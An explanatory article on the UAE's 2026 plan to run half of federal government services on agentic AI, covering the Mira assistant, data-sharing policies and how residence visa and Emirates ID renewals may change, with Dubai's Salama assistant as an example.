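# What the UAE's 2026 agentic AI government plan changes for residents' visas, licences and fines

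## What the UAE announced in April 2026 and which services it covers

On 23 April 2026 the federal Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that within two years it would move half of the national government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out across several systems, rather than only answering questions. Most people in the UAE, a federation of seven emirates, are foreign nationals on residence visas, which they must renew every few years along with an identity card and, for many of them, a work permit, driving licence or trade licence. Newspapers in the country soon told residents what the plan could mean for their visas, licences and fines. The Cabinet's own announcement was about how government operates, so connecting it to any particular transaction takes some care.

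The official account is Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, aims to move half of government to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. The deadline is April 2028 if the two years start on the day of the announcement. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister, oversees the project, and a task force under Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, carries it out. Ministries and other federal bodies are to change over in phases, and the government will assess performance and impact before extending the rollout. The government expects lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services.

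Over the two years, the government will assess ministers, their directors general and their organisations on their ability to adopt the new model, their speed in applying the new standards, their understanding of the technology and their mastery of AI tools. Sheikh Mohammed's post on X, which Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) reproduced the same day, listed three criteria: speed of adoption, quality of implementation, and mastery of AI in redesigning government work. Only "quality of implementation" might count against a minister whose AI agents mishandle people's applications. The other criteria reward getting systems running, so a minister in a hurry has good reason to start with the services that are easiest to convert.

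Two less prominent decisions from the same meeting could matter a good deal to someone renewing a visa. The Cabinet approved one policy that makes digital records the official source of core data for government services, and another under which authorities collect each piece of data once and share it securely among themselves. The sharing policy also covers the emirates' own authorities and the private sector. An AI agent can renew a permit without asking for another passport copy only if it can get the passport details from an authority that already holds them.

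### Agentic AI, chatbots and online forms

A chatbot can tell a resident how to renew an expiring Emirates ID, the identity card that every citizen and resident must hold. It can give the fee, the required documents and the address of the right web page, but it can't submit the application. The resident can apply through an online form, but has to find it, fill it in, upload the documents, pay, and check back later for the result. *Agentic AI is coming to UAE government services*, Varghese's explainer in the newspaper Gulf News, contrasts this routine with an AI agent handling a visa renewal. Once the resident asks for the renewal, the agent checks eligibility, retrieves existing records, flags any missing document, submits the application, pays the fee and sends updates. Varghese points out that all the old steps still happen, but the resident no longer sees them.

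Ordinary automation falls between the form and the agent. A program that sends a reminder thirty days before a card expires follows a preset rule, regardless of other circumstances. An agent chooses its next step based on what it finds. For example, if the passport on file has expired, it can ask for the new one before it applies. Ibrahim (2026), in *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed*, similarly distinguishes chatbots and basic automation from systems that process workflows and coordinate tasks with limited human intervention. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* also defines AI agents by their limited supervision.

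Al Gergawi came closest to giving an official definition of agentic AI when he addressed more than 400 senior officials at a government retreat in Abu Dhabi in May. According to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026), he said it differs from generative AI tools because it goes beyond retrieving information and carries out whole chains of tasks. He compared it to "having an additional team member who executes the tasks you assign".

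That comparison leaves open which job the new team member would do. In a visa renewal, somebody prepares the application and somebody at the authority decides it. Varghese's example is mostly about preparing and submitting. Sheikh Mohammed's "decision-making" would seem to include deciding as well, and in April he also spoke of AI running a series of actions without human intervention. Other official language is milder. Emarat Al Youm's *القرقاوي* (2026), which reports a June speech by Al Gergawi, uses the Arabic name for the technology, which literally means "assistant artificial intelligence", and describes the aim as work models supported by this assistant AI. Huda Al Hashimi, the deputy minister in charge of the project's strategy track, offered the motto "Human leads, AI enables" in August. An agent that gathers documents for a human official would fit all of these descriptions except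 the April one. They do not settle whether an agent may approve or refuse a residence visa without an official looking at the case.

### From newspaper examples to an official list

The April statement contains nothing about residents' visas, licences or fines. The word "visa" appears once, in a reference to visa facilitation as one of the subjects of 16 international agreements and memoranda that the Cabinet approved at the same meeting.

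The everyday examples are reasonable guesses by Varghese, a journalist, about where the technology might go, and most are worded as possibilities. Renewing a driving licence or paying a traffic fine "could" become a single request. Visa renewals and business registrations could take minutes instead of days. A business owner could get a licence within minutes, and a resident changing jobs could have the visa, the Emirates ID and related records updated without separate applications. Varghese quotes no official in support of these examples. A hurried reader could easily mistake them for part of the announcement, because the headline is firmer ("What will change for residents") and Varghese writes in one passage that readers no longer need to know which authority handles which service, as if that were already true.

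Officials took a first step towards naming services on 18 May. As Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* records, the Cabinet approved a list of federal services to move to agentic AI in "Phase One", in four categories:

- Citizens' Services
- Residents' Services
- Business Sector Services
- General Public Services

Sheikh Mohammed added that the first package would include service bundles, which combine several related transactions, often from different authorities, into one request. By May the government had therefore confirmed that the plan included residents' transactions, but it had not named any. The statement lists only the four headings, and the government does not appear to have published the full list since.

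Later reports make it harder to say what the list contained. In June, more than 300 officials and specialists from 50 federal entities met for a workshop at the start of implementation, and each entity had to choose at least one service or process to implement within 90 days, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *UAE government accelerates adoption of agentic AI*. It is unclear why they were still choosing if the Cabinet had already settled the Phase One services in May. Perhaps the list set the range of services and each entity chose where to start within it. In September, a ministerial council under Sheikh Mansour reviewed the results of the first phase, which had consisted of building capabilities, surveying and assessing the government's services, operations and tasks, and setting priorities, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews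 Second Phase* (2026). The projects that ministries had submitted were to launch in the next phase. On this account, Phase One was largely preparation, and residents who expected the May list to bring working services by the summer had understandably misread it.

Reports late in the year named specific transactions and described Mira, the government assistant that opens to the public in March 2027. In November, Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, reported that residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare would come first. In December, more than seven months after the April announcement, Ata (2026), in *UAE residents can now test the future of government services*, listed services from 27 federal entities that visitors to GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai, could try out. They included residence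 permit and Emirates ID renewals, employment contracts and the payment of traffic fines. Without the May list, it is not possible to check how far it overlaps with the December one.

### Half of what?

The figure has stayed at 50%, but the description of what it covers has changed. In April it was half of "sectors, services and operations". The Cabinet's framework in May dropped "sectors" and made it "at least" half of federal services and operations. In June, TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* gave the wording as "operations, procedures and services". In August, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), from the news agency ANI, gave it as "operations, services, and tasks". In November Al Gergawi used the April wording again. These may only be differences in drafting, but a sector such as healthcare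 is a very different unit from a task such as checking a passport photograph, and the two can't be added together without a rule for doing so.

Federal entities ran 1,633 digital services in 2025 and completed more than 308 million digital transactions, according to figures that the Cabinet reviewed in September and that appear in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Half would be about 817 services or 154 million transactions. Use must be very uneven across services, because everyone in the country needs an Emirates ID and hardly anyone needs a federal permit to import a protected animal. The government could therefore convert 817 seldom-used services without changing most residents' dealings with it, or cover half of all transactions by converting a fairly small number of busy services.

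Bundled services also complicate the count. One item in the December trial was a package of 13 government services for industrial investors, which could count as one converted service or as 13. The choice changes both the number of converted services and the total used to calculate their share.

The plan also covers internal government work that residents never see. Al Gergawi divided the project into five tracks in May, two of which have their own 50% target. The operations track is to move half of "institutional operations" to agentic AI, through teams for human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit. The government services track is to do the same for half of government services. The speech supports treating these as separate targets, which is the most helpful reading for residents because progress in the finance department could not then make up for unchanged visa services.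 But the Cabinet's wording, half of "services and operations", would also allow a single combined count, in which internal work could make up much of the total. The first four agents, launched at the same retreat, show how that might happen. They handle procurement, tax auditing, technical support and "customer happiness", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services*, and even the customer happiness agent supplies information to the human staff who deal with the public.

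The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each set a goal of converting 75% of their own operations and services to AI agents, Middle East AI News reported in June in *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. Under the May framework, a team within each ministry or entity, led by the minister or head, sets targets and chooses the indicators for judging the change. This means the people whom the government is assessing on speed also help decide what counts as converted. They could count a service only when an agent completes the whole transaction, or as soon as an agent handles one step.

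No official said in these statements which count applies or what a service must be able to do to qualify. Until one does, residents cannot tell from the 50% target whether a particular renewal will change by 2028.

### Federal services and emirate services

The target applies only to the federal government. Each emirate has its own government, which runs many of the services residents use most, and several everyday transactions involve both levels. The table shows who runs each service and which transactions were on Ata's list of services in the December trial.

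| Transaction | Who runs it | Under the federal plan? | In the December 2026 trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residence visa | The Federal Authority for Identity, Citizenship, Customs and Port Security (ICP) in most emirates; the General Directorate of Residency and Foreigners Affairs in Dubai | Yes for the ICP; unclear for Dubai's directorate | Yes, renewal |
| Emirates ID | ICP | Yes | Yes, renewal |
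| Work permit | The federal Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation; free-zone authorities for many companies in their zones | Yes for the ministry's permits | Employment contracts only |
| Trade licence | The emirate's economic department, or a free-zone authority | No | No |
| Driving licence | The emirate's licensing authority (in Dubai, the Roads and Transport Authority); some emirates use the federal Ministry of Interior's system | Not in Dubai; possibly where the ministry's system handles it | No |
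| Traffic fine | Police and transport authorities in each emirate issue fines; the Ministry of Interior also takes payment | Yes for payment through the ministry | Yes, payment |

A free zone is a business district with its own regulator, which licenses the companies inside it.

Varghese's explainer overlooks this division and treats the platforms of the federal government and those of Digital Dubai, the emirate's own digital authority, as one system. Two of its most appealing examples, the business licence that arrives within minutes and the one-request driving licence, are mainly the responsibility of the emirates. They could still happen, because the emirates have AI plans too. The National noted in April that Abu Dhabi already aimed to become the world's first AI-enabled government by 2027. A shopkeeper in Dubai may well renew a trade licence through an AI agent some day, but the federal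 deadline of April 2028 does not oblige Dubai to offer that service.

The data-sharing policy narrows the gap a little because it covers the emirates' authorities as well as federal ones. A federal AI agent might use it to look up a trade licence when the owner applies for a visa, but the emirate that issued the licence would still be responsible for renewing it. Residence visas are harder to classify. Federal law governs them everywhere, but a separate directorate handles them in Dubai, and the federal statements don't indicate whether a renewal there counts towards the half.

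## Mira, the assistant residents are to use from March 2027

Residents will deal with the federal side of the plan mainly through Mira, a phone assistant that Sheikh Mohammed launched on 23 November 2026 at Expo City Dubai before about 1,000 federal officials. In a post on X that the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reproduced in Arabic, he promised every citizen, resident and visitor a single phone interface for all government services. People would talk to Mira in plain language, and it would answer questions about government transactions, carry out the transactions, coordinate with the authorities involved and supply official documents, at any hour and from anywhere.

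He gave five examples of users: a parent asking how a child at a government school is doing, a patient tracking appointments and talking to a doctor by phone, an investor renewing contracts, a pensioner asking about a pension, and a citizen renewing a passport or identity card. None of them is a foreign resident with an expiring visa. The parent and the pensioner only want information, which an ordinary chatbot could give them if it had access to their records. The investor and the citizen need something done, so for them Mira would have to be an AI agent as Al Gergawi defined the term in May.

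The government already had an AI assistant, U-Ask, before Mira. The UAE Government's *U Ask*, a page on the national portal u.ae, describes it as a conversational assistant that simplifies access to government information and services. Saseendran reported from Mira's launch that Al Gergawi called Mira the first government assistant designed to work for all citizens and residents. That claim makes most sense if "work" means completing a transaction rather than helping someone find it.

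### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | Sheikh Mohammed outlines a new direction for government services |
| 23 November 2026 | Sheikh Mohammed launches Mira |
| 25 November 2026 | The Cabinet approves Mira as the unified platform for federal services |
| December 2026 | Visitors to the GITEX fair try out services at Mira Lab |
| March 2027 | The first services open to the public |
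| End of 2027 | All federal services are due on Mira |
| April 2028 | Half of federal sectors, services and operations are due to use agentic AI |

Al Gergawi presented the launch as the follow-up to the October announcement. The 50% target was about six months old by then, and federal entities had been choosing which of their services to convert. On 25 November, Sheikh Mohammed announced executive teams to speed up the work and told every federal entity to connect its services to Mira within Cabinet-approved timelines, according to the official text in Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). He did not give the timelines for individual ministries, so residents can't look up when a particular service is due.

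Mohamed bin Taliah, the assistant minister who runs the project's government services track, named the areas that will come first: residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. The first two matter most to foreign residents, since the UAE issues its passports to citizens. The areas are broad, and "services related to residency" could cover anything from checking an expiry date to sponsoring a spouse. Bin Taliah did not promise services for traffic fines or employment contracts in March, although both were shown in December, which suggests that they are fairly far along.

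Sheikh Mohammed made a broader statement to the Cabinet, saying that Mira would be available from March to everyone who uses government services. Al Bayan's account is closer to bin Taliah's. It says that a first phase of services will be ready in March and that further packages will follow gradually. Both accounts can be true if everyone can use Mira in March, but only for some services.

The pace after that looks very ambitious. Federal entities had 1,633 digital services in 2025, and moving them all onto Mira between the start of March and the end of December 2027 would mean adding about 163 a month. Merging related services into bundles would reduce the number, and many small services may need only a simple connection. Still, the entities had a lot left to do when Al Gergawi joined service teams at the end of November for a workshop on preparing for March, which Al Bayan also covered.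 He told them that the government was moving from developing services to redesigning the whole experience of using them, which is a demanding change for a ministry with three months left.

Connecting a service to Mira probably requires less than converting it to agentic AI, judging by the last two deadlines in the table. All federal services are due on Mira by December 2027, but only half are due to use agentic AI by April 2028. If joining Mira made a service agentic, the government would reach double its target four months early. A resident might therefore request a permit through Mira and still wait in the same queue for the same official as before.

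### How a request would go

On 2 September, nearly three months before the launch, the UAE Government (2026) published a comparison on u.ae of the traditional and agentic experiences. In the traditional experience, people search for the right service and complete each step themselves, while in the agentic one they explain what they need in their own words. The assistant then helps to identify the service, collects the available information, completes "permitted actions" and follows up on the request. Bin Taliah's description of Mira in November follows much the same order, with more detail on the middle steps.

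Suppose a nurse has to renew a federal licence. The December test includes renewing healthcare professionals' licences, but officials have not published the steps for this service, so the details here are an illustration.

1. **The nurse states the need.** Today she would look for the right website and form. With Mira she would write or say that her nursing licence runs out next month. Bin Taliah promised that people could use their own languages. Sheikh Mohammed's Arabic post has a phrase closer to "simple language", meaning everyday words instead of official ones. For a nurse who speaks Malayalam or Tagalog the difference is considerable, and neither phrase tells her whether Mira will understand her in March.

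2. **Mira identifies the service and the authority.** Bin Taliah said that people would no longer have to remember which entity provides what, or understand the different requirements. Everything afterwards depends on this step. If Mira mistook a renewal for a transfer to a new employer, it could carry out every later step perfectly and still produce the wrong result.

3. **Mira draws on existing records.** It would use relevant information that government entities hold, such as the nurse's identity details and her current licence. She should not have to type them in again.

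4. **Mira prepares the documents.** Bin Taliah said that it would prepare and present them on the customer's behalf. It can do this only with documents that the government has. A training certificate from a hospital abroad would still have to come from the nurse, at least the first time.

5. **Somebody confirms, and Mira acts.** Al Bayan's launch report lists reviewing data, confirming requests and completing transactions among the steps with which Mira helps, according to the requirements of each service. The Arabic sentence can mean that the nurse checks the details and gives the go-ahead with Mira's help, or that Mira does both for her.

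6. **Mira reports back.** The official comparison includes following up on the request, and Sheikh Mohammed said that Mira would supply people's government documents. The renewed licence could therefore arrive in the same conversation.

The fifth step matters most to the nurse, because a mistake there could make her lose money or her right to work. The official descriptions are also vaguest about this step. In the comparison, the assistant completes permitted actions, with no indication of who permits them. The same page describes the wider framework as enabling AI systems to "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks", but its account of what an assistant does for a resident doesn't mention decisions. The page, like the April statement, therefore leaves open whether an agent may decide an application or only prepare it.

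At GITEX, Al Gergawi also talked about moving from services that people have to request to services that anticipate their needs at different stages of life, according to Ata. Officials call a service proactive when the government starts it, for example before a permit expires. Mira might then write to the nurse first. But at the launch Al Gergawi had said that people only had to explain what they needed for the transaction to begin, and all five of Sheikh Mohammed's examples start with the user. Proactive renewals are best treated as a later aim until officials set a date for one.

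### Identity, records and FedAI

Mira has to identify its users before it can renew anything, and Sheikh Mohammed said that it would recognise them. U-Ask relies on UAE Pass, the national digital identity that people use to log in to government services and sign documents, and on direct connections between government computer systems. Mira will presumably need both. Renewing someone's licence requires at least as strong an identity check as answering their questions.

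The next issue is the records, and the two policies that the Cabinet approved in April address most of it. Suppose that the health ministry has the nurse's old passport number and the ICP, the federal identity authority, has the new one. An official who noticed the mismatch would probably call someone or ask for a copy of the passport, but a program needs a rule for resolving it. The digital records policy helps to supply that rule by giving digital records official standing, though someone still has to decide which authority's record counts when two differ. The data-sharing policy would then let the ministry get the current number without asking the nurse.

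Each authority has to connect its own databases to others, because neither policy does this, which is why the November order to connect services to Mira is so important. Errors in shared records can also do more harm. At present, a misspelt name in one ministry's files may cause trouble only at that ministry. Once several authorities rely on the same record, the misspelling can turn up in every application Mira prepares.

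On 25 November the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal entities can develop and run agentic AI. It is meant to be "sovereign", which in this context normally means that the state keeps control of the systems and the data on them. Entities will be able to share what they build, so if one ministry makes a good agent for checking passport details, the next need not pay for another. FedAI also includes a National AI Gateway, which Gulf News describes as a single secure point of access. In ordinary software, requests pass through a gateway, where the operator can check permissions and keep a log. If the government's gateway works like that, it could help investigators reconstruct what an agent did with someone's application. However, a fault in a shared component could affect many services at once.

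The Cabinet approved its strategy for agentic AI at the same meeting, with several numerical targets:

- training for 80,000 federal employees
- at least 90% of agentic AI models and systems within secure government infrastructure
- at least 50% less time to carry out government operations and develop strategies
- a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of government outputs

The second target allows up to a tenth of the systems to run elsewhere, and the published wording does not indicate whether any of those would handle residents' records. The last target is hard to interpret because a service that already gets 95 applications in 100 right cannot become 90% more accurate. If the government means 90% fewer errors, the same service would go from five mistakes in 100 applications to one in 200. Anyone checking that would need to know how many mistakes the service makes now.

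Ministers also approved a National Zero Trust Security Policy. Under "zero trust", a computer system checks each request separately and does not grant access to a person or program just because it is already inside the network. This suits an assistant that works across many authorities' systems, because someone who took control of Mira, or tricked it, should not automatically get everything those authorities hold. How well the policy protects residents will depend on how the entities apply it, and they had little more than three months between the Cabinet's approval and Mira's opening.

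### What visitors could test at Mira Lab

In December the government let the public try some of this at GITEX, at a stand called Mira Lab. Both Ata and Al Bayan's *حكومة الإمارات تطلق «مختبر ميره» في «جيتكس 2026» لاختبار خدمات المستقبل* (2026) report that 27 federal entities took part, compared with the 50 entities that attended the June workshop where implementation began.

The renewals and fine payments that interest most residents were only part of the list. Visitors could also try:

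- registering at a higher education institution and having academic certificates attested
- booking medical appointments and talking to Amal, a virtual health assistant
- getting other documents attested digitally
- applying for a card for people of determination, the official UAE term for people with disabilities
- applying for an inflation allowance or registering insured people
- licensing a private boat or obtaining a chartered accountant's licence

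The fair also featured some financial, tax and regulatory services. The range is impressive and more useful to residents than the May list, which had only four headings, but it mixes very different kinds of work. Booking an appointment mostly means finding a free slot, while issuing a card for people of determination requires somebody to judge whether the applicant qualifies. A smooth conversation at a fair shows little about how the government will make that judgement.

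Visitors were to comment on accessibility, efficiency and ease of use. Bin Taliah said government teams and users would test and refine the services together, and the comments would help entities assess their efficiency, find what needs improving and make sure they are ready for the rollout. Al Gergawi said the teams would incorporate the feedback before the first services open in March. That gives them about three months, which is enough time to rewrite a confusing question but perhaps not to repair a weak connection between two ministries' databases.

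The government does not appear to have published any results. Ata and Al Bayan both wrote as the lab was being launched, when there was little to report beyond the services on display. Even a good score for ease of use would be incomplete, because people who go to a technology fair are probably more comfortable with an AI assistant than the average resident and are unlikely to bring awkward cases, such as an expired passport or a sponsor who has left the country. Ata's report also does not make clear whether visitors actually renewed permits at the stand or only saw a demonstration.

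El-Sayed Bakhit, a professor of media at Zayed University, suggested more demanding measures to Al Bayan after the launch. He would judge Mira by how much time it saves, how many steps it removes and what share of transactions it completes at the first attempt. The last figure would be the most valuable to residents, because an assistant can be quick and pleasant to use and still make people start again. It would need to be paired with a figure for transactions that were completed but turned out to be wrong. Saleh Al Hammouri, an adviser at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, would also measure users' trust and satisfaction.

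### Will the existing apps and service centres close?

Aletihad's Arabic headline on the Cabinet meeting calls Mira the "unified and exclusive" platform for the government's services. "Exclusive" could mean that residents who prefer a website or a counter will lose those options. Ata's report in English uses only the phrases "unified platform" and "a single point of access". It adds that people will not need to navigate multiple platforms and channels, which does not mean the other channels will close.

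Sheikh Mohammed instructed federal entities to connect their services to Mira, which they can do while keeping their own apps. "Exclusive" might mean that the old apps will eventually close, that ministries are not allowed to build rival assistants, or that Mira will be the only place where all federal services appear together. The government does not appear to have announced a closing date for any federal app, website or service centre, so the safest assumption is that these will still be available in March 2027, particularly as Mira will open with only some of the services.

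The UAE already has a single platform for government services, and it did not replace the other channels. UAE Government's *Unified Digital Platform (UDP)* describes u.ae as the one platform through which people can get all of the government's services, which is very close to what Mira now promises. Yet UAE Government's *Service channels* describes those services as available through many online and offline channels, all of which take payment. Evidently u.ae had not solved the problem by November, when Rashid Al Kaitoob, a lawyer, welcomed Mira because it would end the scattering of services across apps and platforms. Mira may do better, since it is supposed to complete transactions and the Cabinet has ordered every federal entity to join.

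Even if Mira is truly exclusive, people in Abu Dhabi should expect to use a second government app, because the commitment for the end of 2027 covers only federal services for now. Abu Dhabi has had its own platform, TAMM, since 2018. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, TAMM brings together services from more than 30 government entities and some private providers, and also has an AI assistant. Al Hammouri thinks Mira will make it easier to link federal and local services.

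The government has given few details of its plans for people who cannot or do not want to use an AI assistant. The official comparison lists "human support when needed" as an aim of the new service design but does not explain who decides when a person needs it. Bakhit expects Mira to relieve pressure on service centres and free employees for complicated transactions and cases that call for professional judgement. Al Hammouri also expects staff to keep responsibility for exceptional cases and oversight. Both seem to assume that counters and employees will remain, but neither speaks for the Cabinet, and their forecasts concern difficult cases rather than a simple renewal for someone without a smartphone. The position of workers whose employers have always filed their paperwork is also unclear, because officials have yet to explain how a company or a typing centre (a shop that prepares government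 applications for a fee) would act for somebody else through a personal assistant.

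## Renewing a residence visa and Emirates ID

Most foreign employees in the UAE rely on a sponsor, usually an employer or a family member, to renew their residence visas. The sponsor must do this before the visa expires, according to the UAE Government's *General provisions for the residence visa*. Only residents on unsponsored visas, which last up to five or ten years, are exempt. In Varghese's main example of agentic AI, a resident asks for a visa renewal and the system does the rest, but he does not mention the sponsor's role. For an employee, someone in the company's personnel department would normally make the request.

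### How a renewal works now

The example in this section is an accountant who works for a private company in Dubai and sponsors her husband. Dubai is the easiest emirate to use as an example because its residency directorate publishes the documents, fees and processing time together and already runs an AI assistant. In recent reports, the directorate's name is the General Directorate of Identity and Foreigners Affairs, with "Identity" replacing "Residency", but people still call it the GDRFA.

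The company can start the renewal 30 days before the visa expires, according to Emirates 24/7's *UAE residence visa renewal guide*. Anyone who wants to renew between one and six months early needs prior approval from GDRFA Dubai or, in the other emirates, from the ICP. The accountant's passport must be valid for at least six more months.

She also has to pass a medical fitness test, as every applicant aged 18 or over does. The property website Property Finder describes it as a blood screening and a chest X-ray at an approved centre. The results take a day or two and usually reach the renewal system electronically. Emirates 24/7 lists health insurance from a UAE-licensed provider among the standard documents for every type of renewal, but GDRFA Dubai doesn't include it in its list for private-sector employees.

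GDRFA Dubai's *Renewing a residence permit for the private sector* lists three documents: a copy of the passport, a recent photograph on a white background and the medical result. The company logs in to the directorate's website or app through UAE Pass, fills in the form and pays. It can also send someone to apply at one of the directorate's own centres or at an Amer centre, an outside office that takes the directorate's applications. GDRFA Dubai expects the renewal to take 48 hours.

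The renewal fee is AED 200. GDRFA Dubai adds two AED 10 charges, an AED 500 "fee inside the country" and an AED 20 delivery charge, for a total of AED 740 (about $200) if all apply. Permits for more than two years cost another AED 100 a year. The medical test and insurance are extra.

The accountant's Emirates ID expires with her visa, but in Dubai she has to renew it separately because a different authority, the ICP, issues the card. ICP accepts renewals from foreign residents once a card has less than six months left. Ajman Government's *Renew ID card* lists issuing the residence permit before receiving the card, so the new card has to wait for the new visa. Penalties start 30 days after the old card expires. In 2024 Economy Middle East listed the cost as AED 100 for the card and AED 40 for the service, plus AED 30 at a typing centre and AED 150 for urgent handling.

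In the other emirates, the ICP handles both documents and offers a combined service. According to Erickson Immigration Group's *UAE Moves Residence Visa and ID Renewal Process Online*, the applicant logs in, chooses the service, checks and updates the data the system has retrieved, pays, applies for the card and receives it by courier. So the ICP's ordinary online form already retrieves records, which is one of the tasks Varghese gives to the AI agent.

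The husband's renewal has to follow his wife's, because a dependant's visa cannot outlast the sponsor's. It can also require more documents. The federal portal's list for dependants includes a certified tenancy contract or proof of home ownership, the sponsor's job contract and passport, and medical insurance. The list covers residence visas in general, so the authority may not ask for every item at each renewal.

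### What an agent could take over

Varghese's agent would do nearly all the desk work for the accountant and her employer, from the eligibility check to the final updates. The table lists the current steps and what an agent could do about each.

| Present step | What an agent could do | Effect on the step |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the visa is about to expire | Read the date from the record and alert the sponsor | Remove |
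| The sponsor's decision to renew | Ask for confirmation | Leave |
| Medical test | Book it and collect the result | Leave the test, remove the paperwork |
| Health insurance | Look up the policy | Leave the policy, remove the proof |
| Finding the service and filling in the form | Identify the service and use existing records | Remove, apart from a final check |
| Photograph and passport copy | Reuse what the authorities hold | Shorten, or remove if the records are current |
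| Payment | Charge a card that the sponsor has approved | Shorten |
| Security check and decision | Approve simple cases, if the authority allows it | Shorten for some applicants |
| Separate Emirates ID application | Pass the same data to the ICP | Remove |
| Fingerprints, if the ICP needs new ones | Book an appointment | Leave |
| Delivery of the card | Track the courier | Leave |

Somebody with authority at the sponsoring company has to agree to each renewal, or at least agree in advance to automatic renewals. This decision is easy to overlook because most renewals are routine, but the accountant's employer may be planning to let her go, or she may be about to leave. If an agent renewed her visa without checking, just because it was about to expire, it would spend the company's money to extend a relationship that one side wanted to end.

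The eligibility check may be more useful than the faster filing. An agent that checked the accountant's records several months ahead could flag that her passport would have only five months left at renewal, giving her time to get a new one from her embassy. At present, she might find out in the last 30 days. An agent could also submit her application before her husband's, which must wait for hers.

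No official has announced a change to visa fees or eligibility as part of the agentic AI plan. The government sets those separately. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2022 On Fees for Services* (2022) fixes each of the ICP's charges, and an AI agent would have to collect the same amounts as a clerk does now. Residents would save money by no longer having to buy help, such as the AED 30 typing-centre charge on an Emirates ID renewal.

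### Salama, the assistant Dubai already has

GDRFA Dubai introduced an AI assistant called Salama in 2024, well before the federal announcement. Emirates 24/7's *Dubai Launches ‘Salama’ Platform for Residency Renewal and Cancellation* (2025) described a platform where individuals could renew or cancel their dependants' permits, pay, and get answers to general visa questions. After the customer logged in with UAE Pass, Salama showed the dependants and how long each could stay. The customer then chose a duration and paid, and the directorate emailed the renewed visa, according to Gulf News' *Dubai launches ‘Salama’ AI platform to ease visa services*.

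Its use has grown fast. Transactions rose by 311.4% between July 2025 and July 2026, to roughly four times as many, though the directorate has not given the number behind the percentage. On 7 December 2026 it extended Salama to WhatsApp. Ata (2026), in *No more service centre visits*, set out the steps:

1. Start a chat with the directorate's official number.
2. Prove identity through UAE Pass.
3. Choose a person from the list of people under the customer's sponsorship.
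4. Choose renewal or cancellation.
5. For a renewal, choose one or two years.
6. Complete the contact and address details.
7. Upload a photograph and a copy of the passport.
8. Complete whatever else the application requires.

*Dubai residents can renew or cancel residency visas through WhatsApp* (Al Shouk, 2026) reports that customers can pay inside WhatsApp with Apple Pay or a bank card. The directorate built the service on LangGraph, a software framework for AI systems that work through several steps, so the service is more like an agent than a chatbot.

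Salama therefore covers most of Varghese's walkthrough. Major Darwish Mohammed Al Mansouri, who heads the development of GDRFA Dubai's main systems, told Gulf News that the system would fill in applications from government records, point out missing documents and keep applicants informed. Daily Imroz's *Dubai visa renewal now just a WhatsApp message away* (2026) relays his account, including the promise that residents won't have to submit the same details again. The sixth and seventh of Ata's steps are hard to reconcile with that promise. Al Bayan's *تجديد الإقامة في دبي عبر «واتساب» خلال 60 ثانية* (2026) reports that customers upload the photograph and passport copy only when necessary, which may explain the discrepancy.

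The third step determines what Salama can do for the accountant. It can renew her husband's visa but probably not her own, because her employer sponsors hers. When the platform opened, Economy Middle East reported that it served individuals and that company services would come later. It is less clear who can use the service on WhatsApp. Al Mansouri expected it to reach "individual customers" before the end of 2026, which is odd if individuals sponsoring relatives could use it from the first day. He may have meant people who hold their own visas without a sponsor, or the first users may mostly have been company representatives.

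Language is another limit. In 2025 Colonel Khalid bin Madia Al Falasi, who runs the directorate's digital services, said Salama worked in more than 40 languages. The WhatsApp version started with Arabic and English, and the directorate plans to reach seven languages, including Chinese, French and Spanish. The five it has named do not include Hindi, Urdu, Malayalam or Tagalog, which many of Dubai's foreign workers speak, but it has yet to name the other two.

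*Dubai residents complete 147 visa transactions via WhatsApp in 36 hours* (Ali, 2026) reports the one early count the directorate has published. Customers completed 147 transactions between the morning of 7 December and 4pm the next day. The total combines renewals with cancellations and leaves out people who started and gave up. By comparison, one of the directorate's service bundles, for people coming to work in Dubai, recorded 1,226,086 transactions in 2026, more than 3,300 a day. A day and a half is too short a period to judge the service by, but nearly everyone renewing a visa in Dubai was still doing it some other way.

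The ICP does not appear to have an equivalent of Salama for the rest of the country. It offers online services, and in December its renewals through Mira were still being tested at Mira Lab.

### Will the renewal start before the resident remembers it?

Al Gergawi wants government services to anticipate people's needs, and visa renewal is among the easiest to anticipate because the government has the expiry date on record. Dubai already does part of this through Salama, which sends reminders six months, three months, two months, one month and one week before a visa expires. When a customer logs in, Salama also picks out permits close to expiry and suggests renewing them.

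The reminders are ordinary automation, like those dentists send. Three of the five arrive before the usual 30-day window opens, when a sponsor cannot renew without special approval, but they still give residents time to prepare. A resident reminded six months before expiry can replace a passport or arrange insurance in good time. Daily Imroz writes that visa holders will receive the reminders, so the accountant could get all five while her employer, the only one who can apply, gets none.

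Al Mansouri described something closer to a proactive service, in which the system would complete the application from existing records and notify the customer, who would then review the details, supply anything missing and pay. But the instructions that Ata and Ali published in December all require the customer to start by opening a chat and sending "Hello", and neither described an application already prepared when the customer arrived. That feature may have been planned for later. Even in Al Mansouri's version, the renewal stops until the customer responds, so a sponsor who ignores the notification is in the same position as one who forgot the date. That is probably right, since a renewal costs money and needs the sponsor's consent.

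### Will days become minutes?

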